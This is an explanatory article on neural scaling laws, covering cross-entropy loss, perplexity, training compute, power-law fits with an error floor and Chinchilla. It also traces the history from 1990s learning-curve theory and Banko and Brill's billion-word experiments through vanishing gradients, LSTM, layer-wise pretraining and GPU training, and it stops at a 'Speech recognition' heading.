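# Neural Scaling Laws and the Growth of Neural-Network Capability since the 1990s

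## What does a neural scaling law say?

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a neural network's prediction error to the number of its adjustable parameters, the amount of training data, or the computation used in training. Error usually falls along a smooth, measurable curve as any of these grows, and each further improvement requires a larger increase than the last. *Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023) covers dozens of papers on such formulas, for tasks from machine translation and speech to board games.

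The best-known scaling laws describe large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a developer can usually afford to train a model of the largest size only once. The developer therefore has to choose the model's size and the amount of training data beforehand, and one way to do so is to fit a scaling curve to many small, cheap models. The same curves later led many people to believe the much larger claim that more computing power would by itself bring more capable machines.

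### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Most of the network's parameters are weights, and the model's size, N, is its number of parameters.

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their web text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. The number of tokens used in training is written D.

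Training starts from random parameters and repeats one cycle, described in Greene's *Compression and Intelligence* (2026). The model assigns probabilities to the next token at each point in a real text. A formula called the loss scores those probabilities against the tokens that actually came next. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After billions of tokens, the predictions are good. This stage is called pretraining. Developers then add further stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for successful outcomes.

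### Loss and perplexity

For language models, the loss is the cross-entropy. It is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

| Probability given to the true next word | Negative natural log |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
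| 0.1 | 2.303 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Average | 1.073 |

The loss on this short text is 1.073 nats per token (a nat is the natural-log counterpart of a bit). Most of it comes from the one word that the model gave only a 10% chance. The loss on a word is zero if the model gave it a probability of 1, and 4.6 nats if the model gave it 0.01.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In this example e^1.073 is 2.92, so on average the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely words. The probabilities of the three words give the same result. Their product is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04, or one in 25, and the cube root of 25 is 2.92. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8, which is roughly where training begins.

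The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it is also called log-perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, treats the two as equivalent and proposes the measure as a common yardstick for AI developers. It also describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is close to literally true. With base-2 logarithms, the same sum gives the number of bits that an ideal code based on the model's probabilities would need to store the text, so a lower loss means better compression of that text. The three words above would take 4.64 bits. Greene notes that real coding schemes come within a couple of bits of this limit on long sequences.

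Two losses are comparable only if they come from the same text, cut into tokens in the same way. If another tokenizer (the program that does the cutting) split the three words into six tokens, and the model still gave the whole passage a probability of 0.04, the average loss would drop from 1.07 to 0.54 without any improvement in prediction. This is one of Zvi's main objections, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), to using perplexity to compare or regulate different companies' models.

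The text should also be new to the model, since a network can memorise what it has trained on. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens as a test set. Hoffmann and colleagues used the training loss instead. They had more text than any run consumed, so each token was new to the model when the loss was measured.

### Training compute

Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For language models there is a rule of thumb:

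C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Backpropagation takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so it adds about 4. Training compute is therefore about 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

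6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Brown and colleagues list 3.14 × 10^23 operations for training GPT-3, because they use the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to do that many. Researchers often measure compute in petaflop/s-days, the work such a machine does in a day, and training GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them.

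The rule omits most of the computation for attention, the operation by which a Transformer (the network design behind nearly all these models) relates each token to earlier ones. Brown and colleagues put this at usually under 10% of the total for the models they compared. The rule also assumes that a model uses every parameter on every token. Some designs use only a share of their parameters on each token, and for those N has to be the number in use.

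The formula depends only on the product of N and D, so a compute budget does not determine how big the model should be. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while its Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, so two very different models used similar amounts of compute.

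### A power law with a floor

No model can reduce the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The same is true of forecasting a fair coin. The best possible forecast gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, and its average loss is 0.693 nats per toss, however much data or computing power the forecaster has. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.9 averages 1.204 nats. Learning the right probabilities can remove the extra 0.511 nats, but the remaining 0.693 comes from the coin's randomness.

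Cross-entropy always splits in this way. One part is the entropy of the data, which is the unpredictability they really have. The other, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match exactly, so a model that keeps improving approaches the entropy from above. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, named the parts the irreducible and the reducible loss and fitted their measurements with a formula of this shape:

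L = E + a/x^b

Here L is the loss, and x is the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of compute. E is the irreducible loss. The constant a sets the scale of the reducible part, and the exponent b sets how fast that part shrinks as x grows.

In a made-up example, E = 1, a = 4 and b = 0.301. With this value of b, each tenfold increase in x halves the reducible loss.

| x | Loss L | Reducible loss L − E | log10 of L − E | log10 of L |
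| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 1.25 | 0.25 | −0.60 | 0.10 |

On logarithmic axes every tenfold increase in x is one step to the right. The logarithm of the reducible loss drops by the same 0.30 at each step, which makes a straight line. The logarithm of the full loss drops by 0.22, then 0.18, 0.12 and 0.08, so that curve bends and flattens towards the floor. Algebra gives the same result for any values of the constants. Subtract E and take logarithms, and the formula becomes

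log(L − E) = log a − b · log x

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b.

Each halving of the reducible loss in the table takes ten times the resources. The multiple stays constant, but the absolute amounts grow rapidly, while the raw loss falls by less each time, first by 2, then by 1, 0.5 and 0.25. With an exponent of b, a halving takes 2^(1/b) times the resources, which is a factor of 4 when b is 0.5 and 1,024 when b is 0.1. Language models have exponents closer to 0.1. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, so halving the loss would take about thirteen doublings, or a model about 9,000 times larger.

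Subtracting the floor can change how a result looks. In Henighan and colleagues' fit for images of 8 by 8 pixels, going from a million to a billion parameters lowers the loss from 3.22 to 3.14, a drop of under 3% that would look like stagnation on a plain chart. But the fit puts the floor at 3.12, so the reducible loss falls to a fifth of its earlier value, and the larger model has learned nearly all the predictable structure in these images.

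E is itself an estimate, from the same curve fit as a and b. It equals the entropy of the data only if an infinitely large network with infinite data could match the true probabilities exactly, an assumption that Henighan and colleagues state openly. They could not get a meaningful value of E for language. Kaplan and colleagues had also seen no bend in their language curves and fitted them without a floor, though they wrote that the trends had to level off eventually. Their rough guess was that the loss would level off at 1.7 nats per token, a perplexity of about 5.5.

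Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues did include a floor, in a formula that handles model size and data together:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The N term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the D term is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. If N grows indefinitely while D stays fixed, the loss approaches E + B/D^β rather than the minimum, E. A developer who enlarges only the model or only the data therefore reaches diminishing returns sooner than the exponents alone would suggest.

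### In what sense it is a law

Researchers fit these formulas to data rather than derive them from a principle that networks must obey. They train a range of models, plot the losses, choose a type of curve and adjust its constants until it passes close to the points. Hoffmann and colleagues did this with more than 400 models, the largest of which had just over 16 billion parameters. People call such a curve a "law" because it is simple, holds over a very wide range, and can be extended to models nobody has trained yet. Hoffmann and colleagues extended theirs to Chinchilla, a model more than four times the size of the largest in the fit, and Chinchilla beat Gopher as they had predicted.

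Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the large-scale properties of a gas regardless of what its individual molecules are doing. The gas law has a firmer basis, because physicists can derive it from the motion of molecules and so know when it will fail. Kaplan and colleagues had no such theory for networks, and they wrote that without one it was hard to tell when their laws could be trusted. Theorists have since proposed several explanations, but *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as an open question.

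It is therefore normal for a scaling law to fail outside the range where it was measured. Villalobos's review divides the usual curve into three parts: a flat start where the network does no better than random guessing, the power law, and a plateau at the irreducible loss. A plain power law describes only the middle part. The review also cites Caballero and colleagues, who found that it is hard to predict from small-scale measurements where a trend will break.

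In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their scaling laws had to break down eventually. If they extended their curve for compute far enough, it predicted a lower loss than their curve for data allowed, so at least one of the two had to fail beyond the point where they crossed. They estimated that point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and thought it was many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, published four months later, used roughly a third of that amount.

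A fit also depends on how the experimenters trained their models. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with the 2020 results to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the steps of gradient descent shrink during training. The earlier team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they could have been.

A scaling law is different from a trend over time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier trend would have given badly wrong predictions. However, the faster decline could come from more compute, better methods or both, so it does not refute any law that relates loss to compute. Testing such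 a law would require plotting the losses against training FLOP instead of date, as Raschka requested.

The turning points in this history, by name:

- 1993: the learning curves of Cortes and colleagues
- 2012: AlexNet
- 2017: the Transformer; the power laws of Hestness and colleagues
- 2020: the language-model laws of Kaplan and colleagues; GPT-3
- 2022: Chinchilla
- 2024: OpenAI's o1
- 2026: OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

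## What was known about error and training data before deep learning?

In the early 1990s, a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories was building neural networks to read handwritten digits. Training one network on the full collection of 60,000 images could take three weeks, and the group had far more ideas for designs than time to train them. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) proposed a way to predict how well a design would do when trained on all the data from a few short runs on part of it.

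Training every design on a small sample and keeping the best can select the wrong one for a larger dataset. A design that does well with few examples may improve slowly as more are added, so its learning curve can cross that of a design that started out worse. Cortes and colleagues illustrated this with a case in which the best design at 10,000 examples is the wrong choice for any database of more than about 15,000. Such crossings are common. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, cite a comparison of two standard methods, logistic regression and decision trees, whose curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets.

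### Two errors, two straight lines

The Bell Labs method needs two measurements from each run. Test error is the error on new examples, and training error is the error on the examples that the network learned from. Training error is lower, because a network can partly memorise a small sample. As the sample grows, memorising gets harder and training error rises, while test error falls. Cortes and colleagues modelled both as power laws that approach the same value:

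test error = a + b/l^α

training error = a − b/l^α

Here l is the number of training examples, b sets the size of the gap and α is the exponent. The floor, a, is the error that this design would still make with unlimited data, so it includes the network's limitations as well as any unpredictability in the task.

A power law with a floor is hard to fit because the floor to subtract isn't known in advance. Using two errors solves this problem. Their sum is 2a for every l, so it plots as a horizontal line that gives a. Their difference is 2b/l^α, because the floor cancels. The logarithm of the difference is log 2b − α · log l. Plotted against log l, this is a straight line with slope −α, and it gives both b and α.

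The model assumes that the two errors approach the floor at the same rate and from the same distance. The second assumption is only for convenience. If the training error has its own constant c in place of b, the difference between the errors is (b + c)/l^α, which is still a straight line on log-log axes, and the weighted sum c × test error + b × training error is constant.

The method has four steps:

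1. Measure the test and training errors at several intermediate sizes of training set.
2. Plot the logarithms of their sum and their difference against the logarithm of l.
3. Fit the two straight lines and read off a, b and α.
4. Use these values to extend both curves to the full database.

In this invented example, someone has trained a design on 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 images and wants to know its error on 64,000.

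| Images | Test error | Training error | Sum | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| 4,000 | 4.2% | 1.8% | 6.0% | 2.4% |
| 16,000 | 3.6% | 2.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| 64,000 (predicted) | 3.3% | 2.7% | 6.0% | 0.6% |

The test and training errors always add up to 6%, so the floor is 3%. The difference between them halves whenever the data quadruples, so α is 1/2. At 64,000 images the difference should be 0.6 points, with the test error 0.3 points above the floor, at 3.3%, and the training error 0.3 points below it. A rival design might have a test error of 5.0% and a training error of 3.0% at 1,000 images. It looks better than the first design, but its errors add up to 8%. If the model holds, its floor is 4%, and no amount of data will bring its test error down to 3.3%.

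### The three-week run

Cortes and colleagues first tried the method on simple one-layer classifiers, which could not perfectly separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Errors measured with training sets of up to 2,560 examples predicted very accurately the errors for sets several times larger. The two straight lines also appeared for a small network with a hidden layer.

Cortes and colleagues ran the practical test on LeNet, their digit reader and a forerunner of later image-recognition networks. They had modified it by adding feature maps, each a set of units that detects one pattern anywhere in the image. After training on 12,000 images, the new version was clearly going to outperform the old one, but it was uncertain whether the improvement would justify three weeks of computing. From three data points, they predicted that its test error after training on all 60,000 images would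 be less than half that of the old network. The measured error from the full run agreed well with the prediction.

This was a single successful forecast across a roughly fivefold increase in data, made by fitting three constants to barely enough points. It was still good enough for the decision at hand, which only required knowing whether the improvement would be large.

Their experiments also showed that harder tasks had a higher floor and a smaller exponent, so the networks learned them less completely and more slowly. No theory of the time explained this link between floor and exponent, but the group suspected that the limited number of inputs, 256, was responsible. Viering and Loog list two later studies that also found signs of the link.

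### Which exponents did theory predict?

Theorists already had reasons to expect power laws, some from results by Vladimir Vapnik, a co-author of the Bell Labs study, and Alexey Chervonenkis. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, begins with the simplest case, in which a learner chooses from a finite list of rules that includes the right one. A rule that errs on a share ε of cases has probability (1 − ε)^l of making no mistakes on l random examples. The chance that any such rule fits every example is therefore at most the number of rules times (1 − ε)^l. With a million rules and 1,000 examples, the learner can be 99% sure that a rule which fits every example errs on less than 1.9% of new cases. With 2,000 examples, the bound is about 0.9%. Doubling the data halves the bound, so the power law's exponent is 1.

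A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of rules with a quantity now called the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of examples that a machine can label in every possible way. If some setting of the machine is exactly right, the error after training on l examples is at most about d/l, ignoring logarithmic factors. If no setting is exactly right, the error exceeds the best achievable by at most about √(d/l), so the bound falls with an exponent of 1/2 as l grows. This rate is slower because of sampling error. When every rule makes some mistakes, the learner has to compare error rates estimated from l examples, and these estimates are off by about 1/√l, as in an opinion poll.

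A real learning curve can fall much faster than these bounds, which cover the worst case because they hold for any distribution of examples and any target. The bounds also give no guarantee when l is smaller than d, yet Haussler and colleagues point to digit-recognition networks that did well with far fewer examples than weights. Viering and Loog add that the worst case can be a different problem at each value of l, whereas a learning curve follows a single problem as l grows.

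Physicists calculated typical behaviour instead. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) applied the mathematics of large physical systems, treating weights as particles and training error as energy. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, describes the usual set-up, in which a "teacher" network defines the correct answers and a "student" network learns from random examples that the teacher has labelled. With few examples, the student usually ends up with mediocre settings, because there are so many of them. Each further example increases the penalty for errors, until the student usually ends up with the much rarer good settings.

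For a one-layer network with continuous weights and very noisy training, Biehl gives an exact formula for error in terms of the number of examples per weight, scaled by the amount of noise. When that ratio is 1, the network is wrong on about 40% of cases. At 10 it is wrong on 9.7%, and at 100 on 1.0%, so error becomes nearly inversely proportional to the ratio. If the weights can only be +1 or −1, the error instead drops suddenly to zero at a ratio of about 1.7. Seung and colleagues found more generally that smooth networks follow a power law in the long run, while others can jump from poor to perfect performance. They also found that the number of examples needed generally grows in proportion to the number of weights.

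The digit classifiers at Bell Labs had a harder task, since no setting of their weights was exactly right. For such tasks, Cortes and colleagues cite calculations showing that training and test error approach the same value as the training set grows. If the network has many weights, the gap between each error and that value shrinks as a power law with an exponent between 1/2 and 1. The exponents they measured fell in that range.

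In *Four Types of Learning Curves*, Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992) classified learning curves by the assumptions behind them. They used the annealed approximation, which averages over possible training sets before taking a logarithm instead of after.

| Labels | Machine | Error for large l |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise-free | Deterministic, with a single correct setting | a/l |
| Noise-free | Deterministic, with a whole region of correct settings | a/l² |
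| Noisy | Deterministic | a/√l |
| Noisy | Stochastic (its outputs are random) | c + a/l |

In this table, a is a constant of proportionality and c is the floor. The exponent is 2 because the wrong settings that still fit the data become both rarer and less wrong, each in proportion to 1/l.

Amari proved a more general result for the cross-entropy loss in *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993). For any noise-free machine with N parameters that sorts inputs into two classes, the loss approaches N/l, where l is the number of training examples, whatever the machine's architecture. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari, in *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*, dropped the requirement that the network be able to match the true rule. They found that the average test and training losses differ only in the sign of the 1/l term, which is the symmetrical pattern in the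 Bell Labs model with α equal to 1. When the network can match the true probabilities, the test loss is H + N/(2l) and the training loss is H − N/(2l), where H is the irreducible loss. A network with 100 parameters and 10,000 examples should therefore have a test loss 0.005 nats above H.

Müller, Finke and colleagues, in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, tested this formula on a parallel supercomputer and already called it a "scaling law". Their networks had up to 256 parameters and trained on up to 32,768 examples. For a network with 212 parameters, the slope of loss plotted against 1/l should have been 106, and they measured 104. The agreement held only for large training sets. With a medium number of examples, the loss fell faster than 1/l.

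In these simulations the student had the same design as the teacher, so a perfect solution always existed. Nobody can assume this for speech or ordinary text. The exponents researchers measured on deep networks in 2017 were much smaller, between 0.07 and 0.35. At those rates, halving the excess error takes about 7 to 20,000 times as much data, rather than twice as much.

### A billion words

Language researchers reached the subject from a practical direction. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, wanted to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. Before designing a better algorithm, they decided to see what would happen if they gave existing ones much more text. The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". Labels cost nothing, because any well-edited text already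 contains the right word. (The same is true of predicting the next word.)

They collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task, and trained four kinds of learner on increasingly large portions. They tested the learners on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, which they had excluded from the training text. Accuracy, averaged over ten sets of confusable words, rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training words and was still rising at a billion. The trend must eventually flatten because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

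*Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, used five learners to compare the benefit of more data with that of a better algorithm. The worst learner trained on about 20 million words beat the best learner trained on one million. One very simple learner counted which word had appeared between the same two neighbours before, and used a single neighbour if it had not seen the pair. Trained on 10 million words, it beat every other learner trained on one million. It was among the best of the five when all were trained on one million words, but the worst at one billion. The choice of algorithm therefore still mattered, but comparisons on the field's standard small datasets were a poor guide to which algorithm would do best with more data.

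Error fell substantially, but slowly relative to the growth in data. Increasing the training data from a million to a billion words cut the error on "then" and "than" from 3.8% to 1.2%, and on "among" and "between" from 18.2% to 9.8%. Two points cannot establish a power law, but a power law with no error floor drawn through them would have an exponent of about 0.16 for "then" and "than" and 0.09 for "among" and "between". Both are far below the exponents of 1/2 to 1 that theorists had derived for simpler settings.

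More text of the same kind would not have removed all the remaining mistakes. Banko and Brill examined errors that one learner still made after training on a billion words. They attributed 57% of these errors, which more data could fix, to informative words the learner had never seen. Another 42% came from contexts that were ambiguous given the few nearby words it could use.

Most language tasks also lacked free labels. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection would take people 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million. When the classifiers labeled new text themselves, accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words of such text, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million, as bias in the examples that the classifiers had selected outweighed the benefit of extra text.

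In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, advised others to "follow the data" by learning from plentiful unlabelled text and using nonparametric models, which have no fixed number of parameters and can grow with the data. They contrasted the Brown Corpus, a collection of a million words, with word-sequence counts that Google had released in 2006 from a trillion words of web pages. The web text was unfiltered and full of spelling and grammatical errors, but it was a million times larger. Pereira, announcing the article, wrote that researchers should stop acting as if their goal were to produce extremely elegant theories. The article gave no formula for how much a given amount of extra text would help.

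### Model size and compute

Nearly all these learning curves had the amount of data on the horizontal axis. Cortes and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each network and treated computation as something to avoid. Banko and Brill noticed that their learners stored more as the training text grew, but they discussed this as a storage problem and did not vary the amount stored separately from the amount of text.

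The theory treated the number of parameters mostly as a penalty. In the formula H + N/(2l), adding parameters raises the test loss, because the network is already large enough to represent the right answer and more parameters only make it easier to fit noise. Murata and colleagues also considered that a larger network may have a lower floor, and they derived a criterion for choosing between a smaller and a larger version of the same network. But they had no rule for how quickly the floor falls as the network grows. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 formula describes this with the term A/N^α, alongside a term for data. Without such a term, and without measurements of error against compute, a developer with a fixed budget could not calculate whether to spend it on a larger network or on more examples.

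## Why did neural networks fall out of favour and then return?

The learning theory of the 1990s gave researchers little reason to build larger neural networks, and by the end of the decade many had stopped working on them. *Neurons Spike Back*, a sociological history of the field by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), describes 1995 to 2007 as a time when neural-network researchers had very little institutional support and conferences refused their papers. In 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a year or two most computer-vision researchers had switched to neural networks.

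### Convex methods and small datasets

Neural networks' main rival was the support-vector machine, which Vapnik and two colleagues introduced in 1992. It separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. Training one is a convex problem, which means that the loss, plotted against the machine's settings, forms a single bowl, and a procedure that keeps going downhill ends at the best settings. A neural network's loss surface can have many low points, and no theorem guaranteed that gradient descent would end at a good one.

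Reviewers raised this objection for years. Yann LeCun, who had built digit readers at Bell Labs, called the attitude "convexitis". In 2007, after the machine-learning conference NIPS turned down their papers, LeCun and his allies drove participants to a separate meeting at a Vancouver hotel, where he gave a talk entitled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" He argued that if networks worked better than the theory could guarantee, the theory was at fault. Later evidence mostly favours him. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, describe a 2014 study by Dauphin and others, which found that the flat points at high loss were typically saddle points, where some direction still leads down, rather than hollows. That study appeared two years after the contest had settled the practical question.

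Support-vector machines also did well on the small datasets of the time, when collections of labelled images usually held tens of thousands of pictures. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, a simple network reached an error rate of 0.70% in 2003, but more complex methods kept beating such networks. A vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that LeCun's ten-layer networks seemed no better than their predecessors, and that LeCun used to answer that there was not enough data.

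More data would have been a problem for the rival method, the support-vector machine. In its standard form, a support-vector machine that draws curved boundaries compares training examples in pairs, and 60,000 images form about 1.8 billion pairs, while 1.2 million form about 720 billion. The computation a neural network needs for one pass through the data grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

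### Vanishing gradients

Networks with many layers should have gained most from extra data, but they were also the hardest to train. Hochreiter, in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, explained why, building on a thesis of 1991. As backpropagation carries an error signal back towards the input, each layer multiplies the signal by the weight of a connection, w, and by the slope, s, of the unit's nonlinear function. Along one path through q layers, the signal therefore changes by the factor

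(w₁ × s₁) × (w₂ × s₂) × … × (w_q × s_q)

The usual nonlinear function was the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^−x), whose slope never exceeds 0.25. Each factor is therefore below 1 in size unless the weight exceeds 4 in size, and training normally starts from small weights. The product of these factors shrinks exponentially with depth.

| Size of each factor | After 5 layers | After 10 layers | After 50 layers |
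| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.00098 | 0.00000095 | 8 × 10^−31 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.00098 | 9 × 10^−16 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 117 |

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the signal that reaches it. If each layer multiplies the signal by 0.25, the signal ten layers back is about a millionth of its original size, so the early layers hardly change while the last ones learn. If the factors are above 1, the signal grows and training can become unstable. A real network adds the signals from many paths, which can reinforce or cancel one another, but the sum still shrinks exponentially with depth if the weights are small enough.

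A larger learning rate does not help, because it enlarges every layer's step by the same proportion, so the early layers still learn more slowly than the later ones by the same ratio. Larger weights help only up to a point, because they push a unit towards the flat ends of the logistic curve. For a unit whose only input is 1, the factor by which it multiplies the gradient peaks at 0.224, with a weight of about 1.5, and falls to 0.0005 with a weight of 10.

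Hochreiter was studying recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and feed their own outputs back in. When trained by backpropagation, such a network is effectively as deep as the sequence is long. In one test, the network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence until the end. A standard training method succeeded in up to 78% of runs when the delay was 4 steps, but never when it was 10 steps, even after 5 million training sequences.

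*Long Short-Term Memory* (LSTM; Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced a memory cell that avoids the shrinking product. At the centre of each cell is a unit with a slope of 1 and a connection to itself with a weight of exactly 1. Every factor along that connection is therefore 1, so the product stays at 1 over any number of steps. Two learned gates multiply what enters and leaves the cell by values between 0 and 1, so that irrelevant inputs do not overwrite the stored value. With a delay of 100 steps, LSTM passed the memory test in every run after about 5,000 training sequences. In a related test, it bridged a delay of 1,000 steps.

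These were small artificial problems. Still, a working remedy for recurrent networks existed about ten years before the revival, so vanishing gradients cannot fully explain why networks stayed out of favour.

### The groups that continued

Cardon and colleagues describe a small, close-knit group around Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, whose only outside support came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). One of their interviewees said just five laboratories in the world could get such networks to work.

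Other groups had other funders. The German Research Foundation supported Hochreiter's work in Munich. Jürgen Schmidhuber, the co-inventor of LSTM, worked at IDSIA, a Swiss institute that the Dalle Molle Foundation set up in 1988. Swiss public money helped pay for IDSIA's handwriting research, as Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) acknowledge in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*.

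Researchers also kept publishing on neural networks. Cardon and colleagues counted citations and found that in the mid-1990s work on neural networks overtook work on symbolic AI, which programs a machine with explicit rules. Their count does not compare neural networks with support-vector machines, and it is consistent with neural networks staying in wide use while losing their standing at the leading conferences on machine learning and computer vision.

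### Training one layer at a time

In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to prepare a deep network for training without sending an error signal through all its layers. They called the result a deep belief network. The method builds the network from the input upwards:

1. Train the first layer alone on unlabelled examples, such as images of digits, until it models which pixels tend to occur together.
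2. Keep that layer fixed and use its outputs as the training data for a second layer.
3. Add further layers in the same way.
4. For a task such as naming the digit, attach labels and adjust the whole network with backpropagation.

Each layer in the first three steps is a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has one set of units for the data and a second, hidden set. Training alternates between sampling the hidden units from the data and sampling imitation data from the hidden units. It raises the weight between two units if they are active together more often on real data than on the imitations, lowers it if they are active together less often, and stops when the two rates match. No training signal crosses more than one layer, so none is shrunk by a long product of small factors. Backpropagation then starts from useful weights instead of random ones.

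Such networks were still small. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) estimated that the 2006 digit network had about 1.6 million parameters. The largest of the four applications they listed had 3.8 million. They wanted to train 100 million parameters, and cited Banko and Brill's work on a billion words as a reason to expect that scale would help.

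### Graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) draws images for video games by performing the same simple operation on many pixels at once. A neural network layer also requires many similar multiplications and additions that do not depend on one another. The card that Raina and colleagues used had 240 small cores, while the ordinary processor they compared it with had two cores, each much more versatile.

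Moving data to the graphics card was slow. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, of which the arithmetic took only 0.5% and the transfer took the rest. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the parameters on the card permanently and sent the training examples over in large batches. For a network layer with 45 million parameters, the card processed a million examples in about 29 minutes, whereas the two-core processor took more than a day. The speed-up ranged from 12 to 72 times and was greatest for the largest models. Training a deep belief network with 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks.

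In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) at IDSIA used the same kind of card to test whether deep networks needed the new methods. They suspected that plain backpropagation had failed only because nobody had run it for long enough. They trained ordinary networks on MNIST from random weights, without layer-by-layer pretraining, and distorted the training images in new ways before each pass so that the same image was rarely used twice.

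| Hidden layers | Parameters (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best network got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. The previous record was 39, set by a more complex method that prepared the network layer by layer. A difference of four digits is too small to prove that the plain network was better, but it had at least matched the earlier method. The graphics card ran backpropagation 40 times faster than the computer's main processor, on which the best run would have taken roughly six months.

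Even the network with nine hidden layers learned well. Its units applied a stretched hyperbolic tangent, whose slope reaches 1.14, so its factors were not limited to 0.25 as they are with the logistic curve. The table also looks like an early scaling curve, since a network with nine times as many parameters had a 29% lower error, but the larger networks also trained for longer, so the effect of size cannot be separated from that of compute. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. In 2011, the group lowered the error to 0.31% with a committee that combined several networks.

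### Speech recognition

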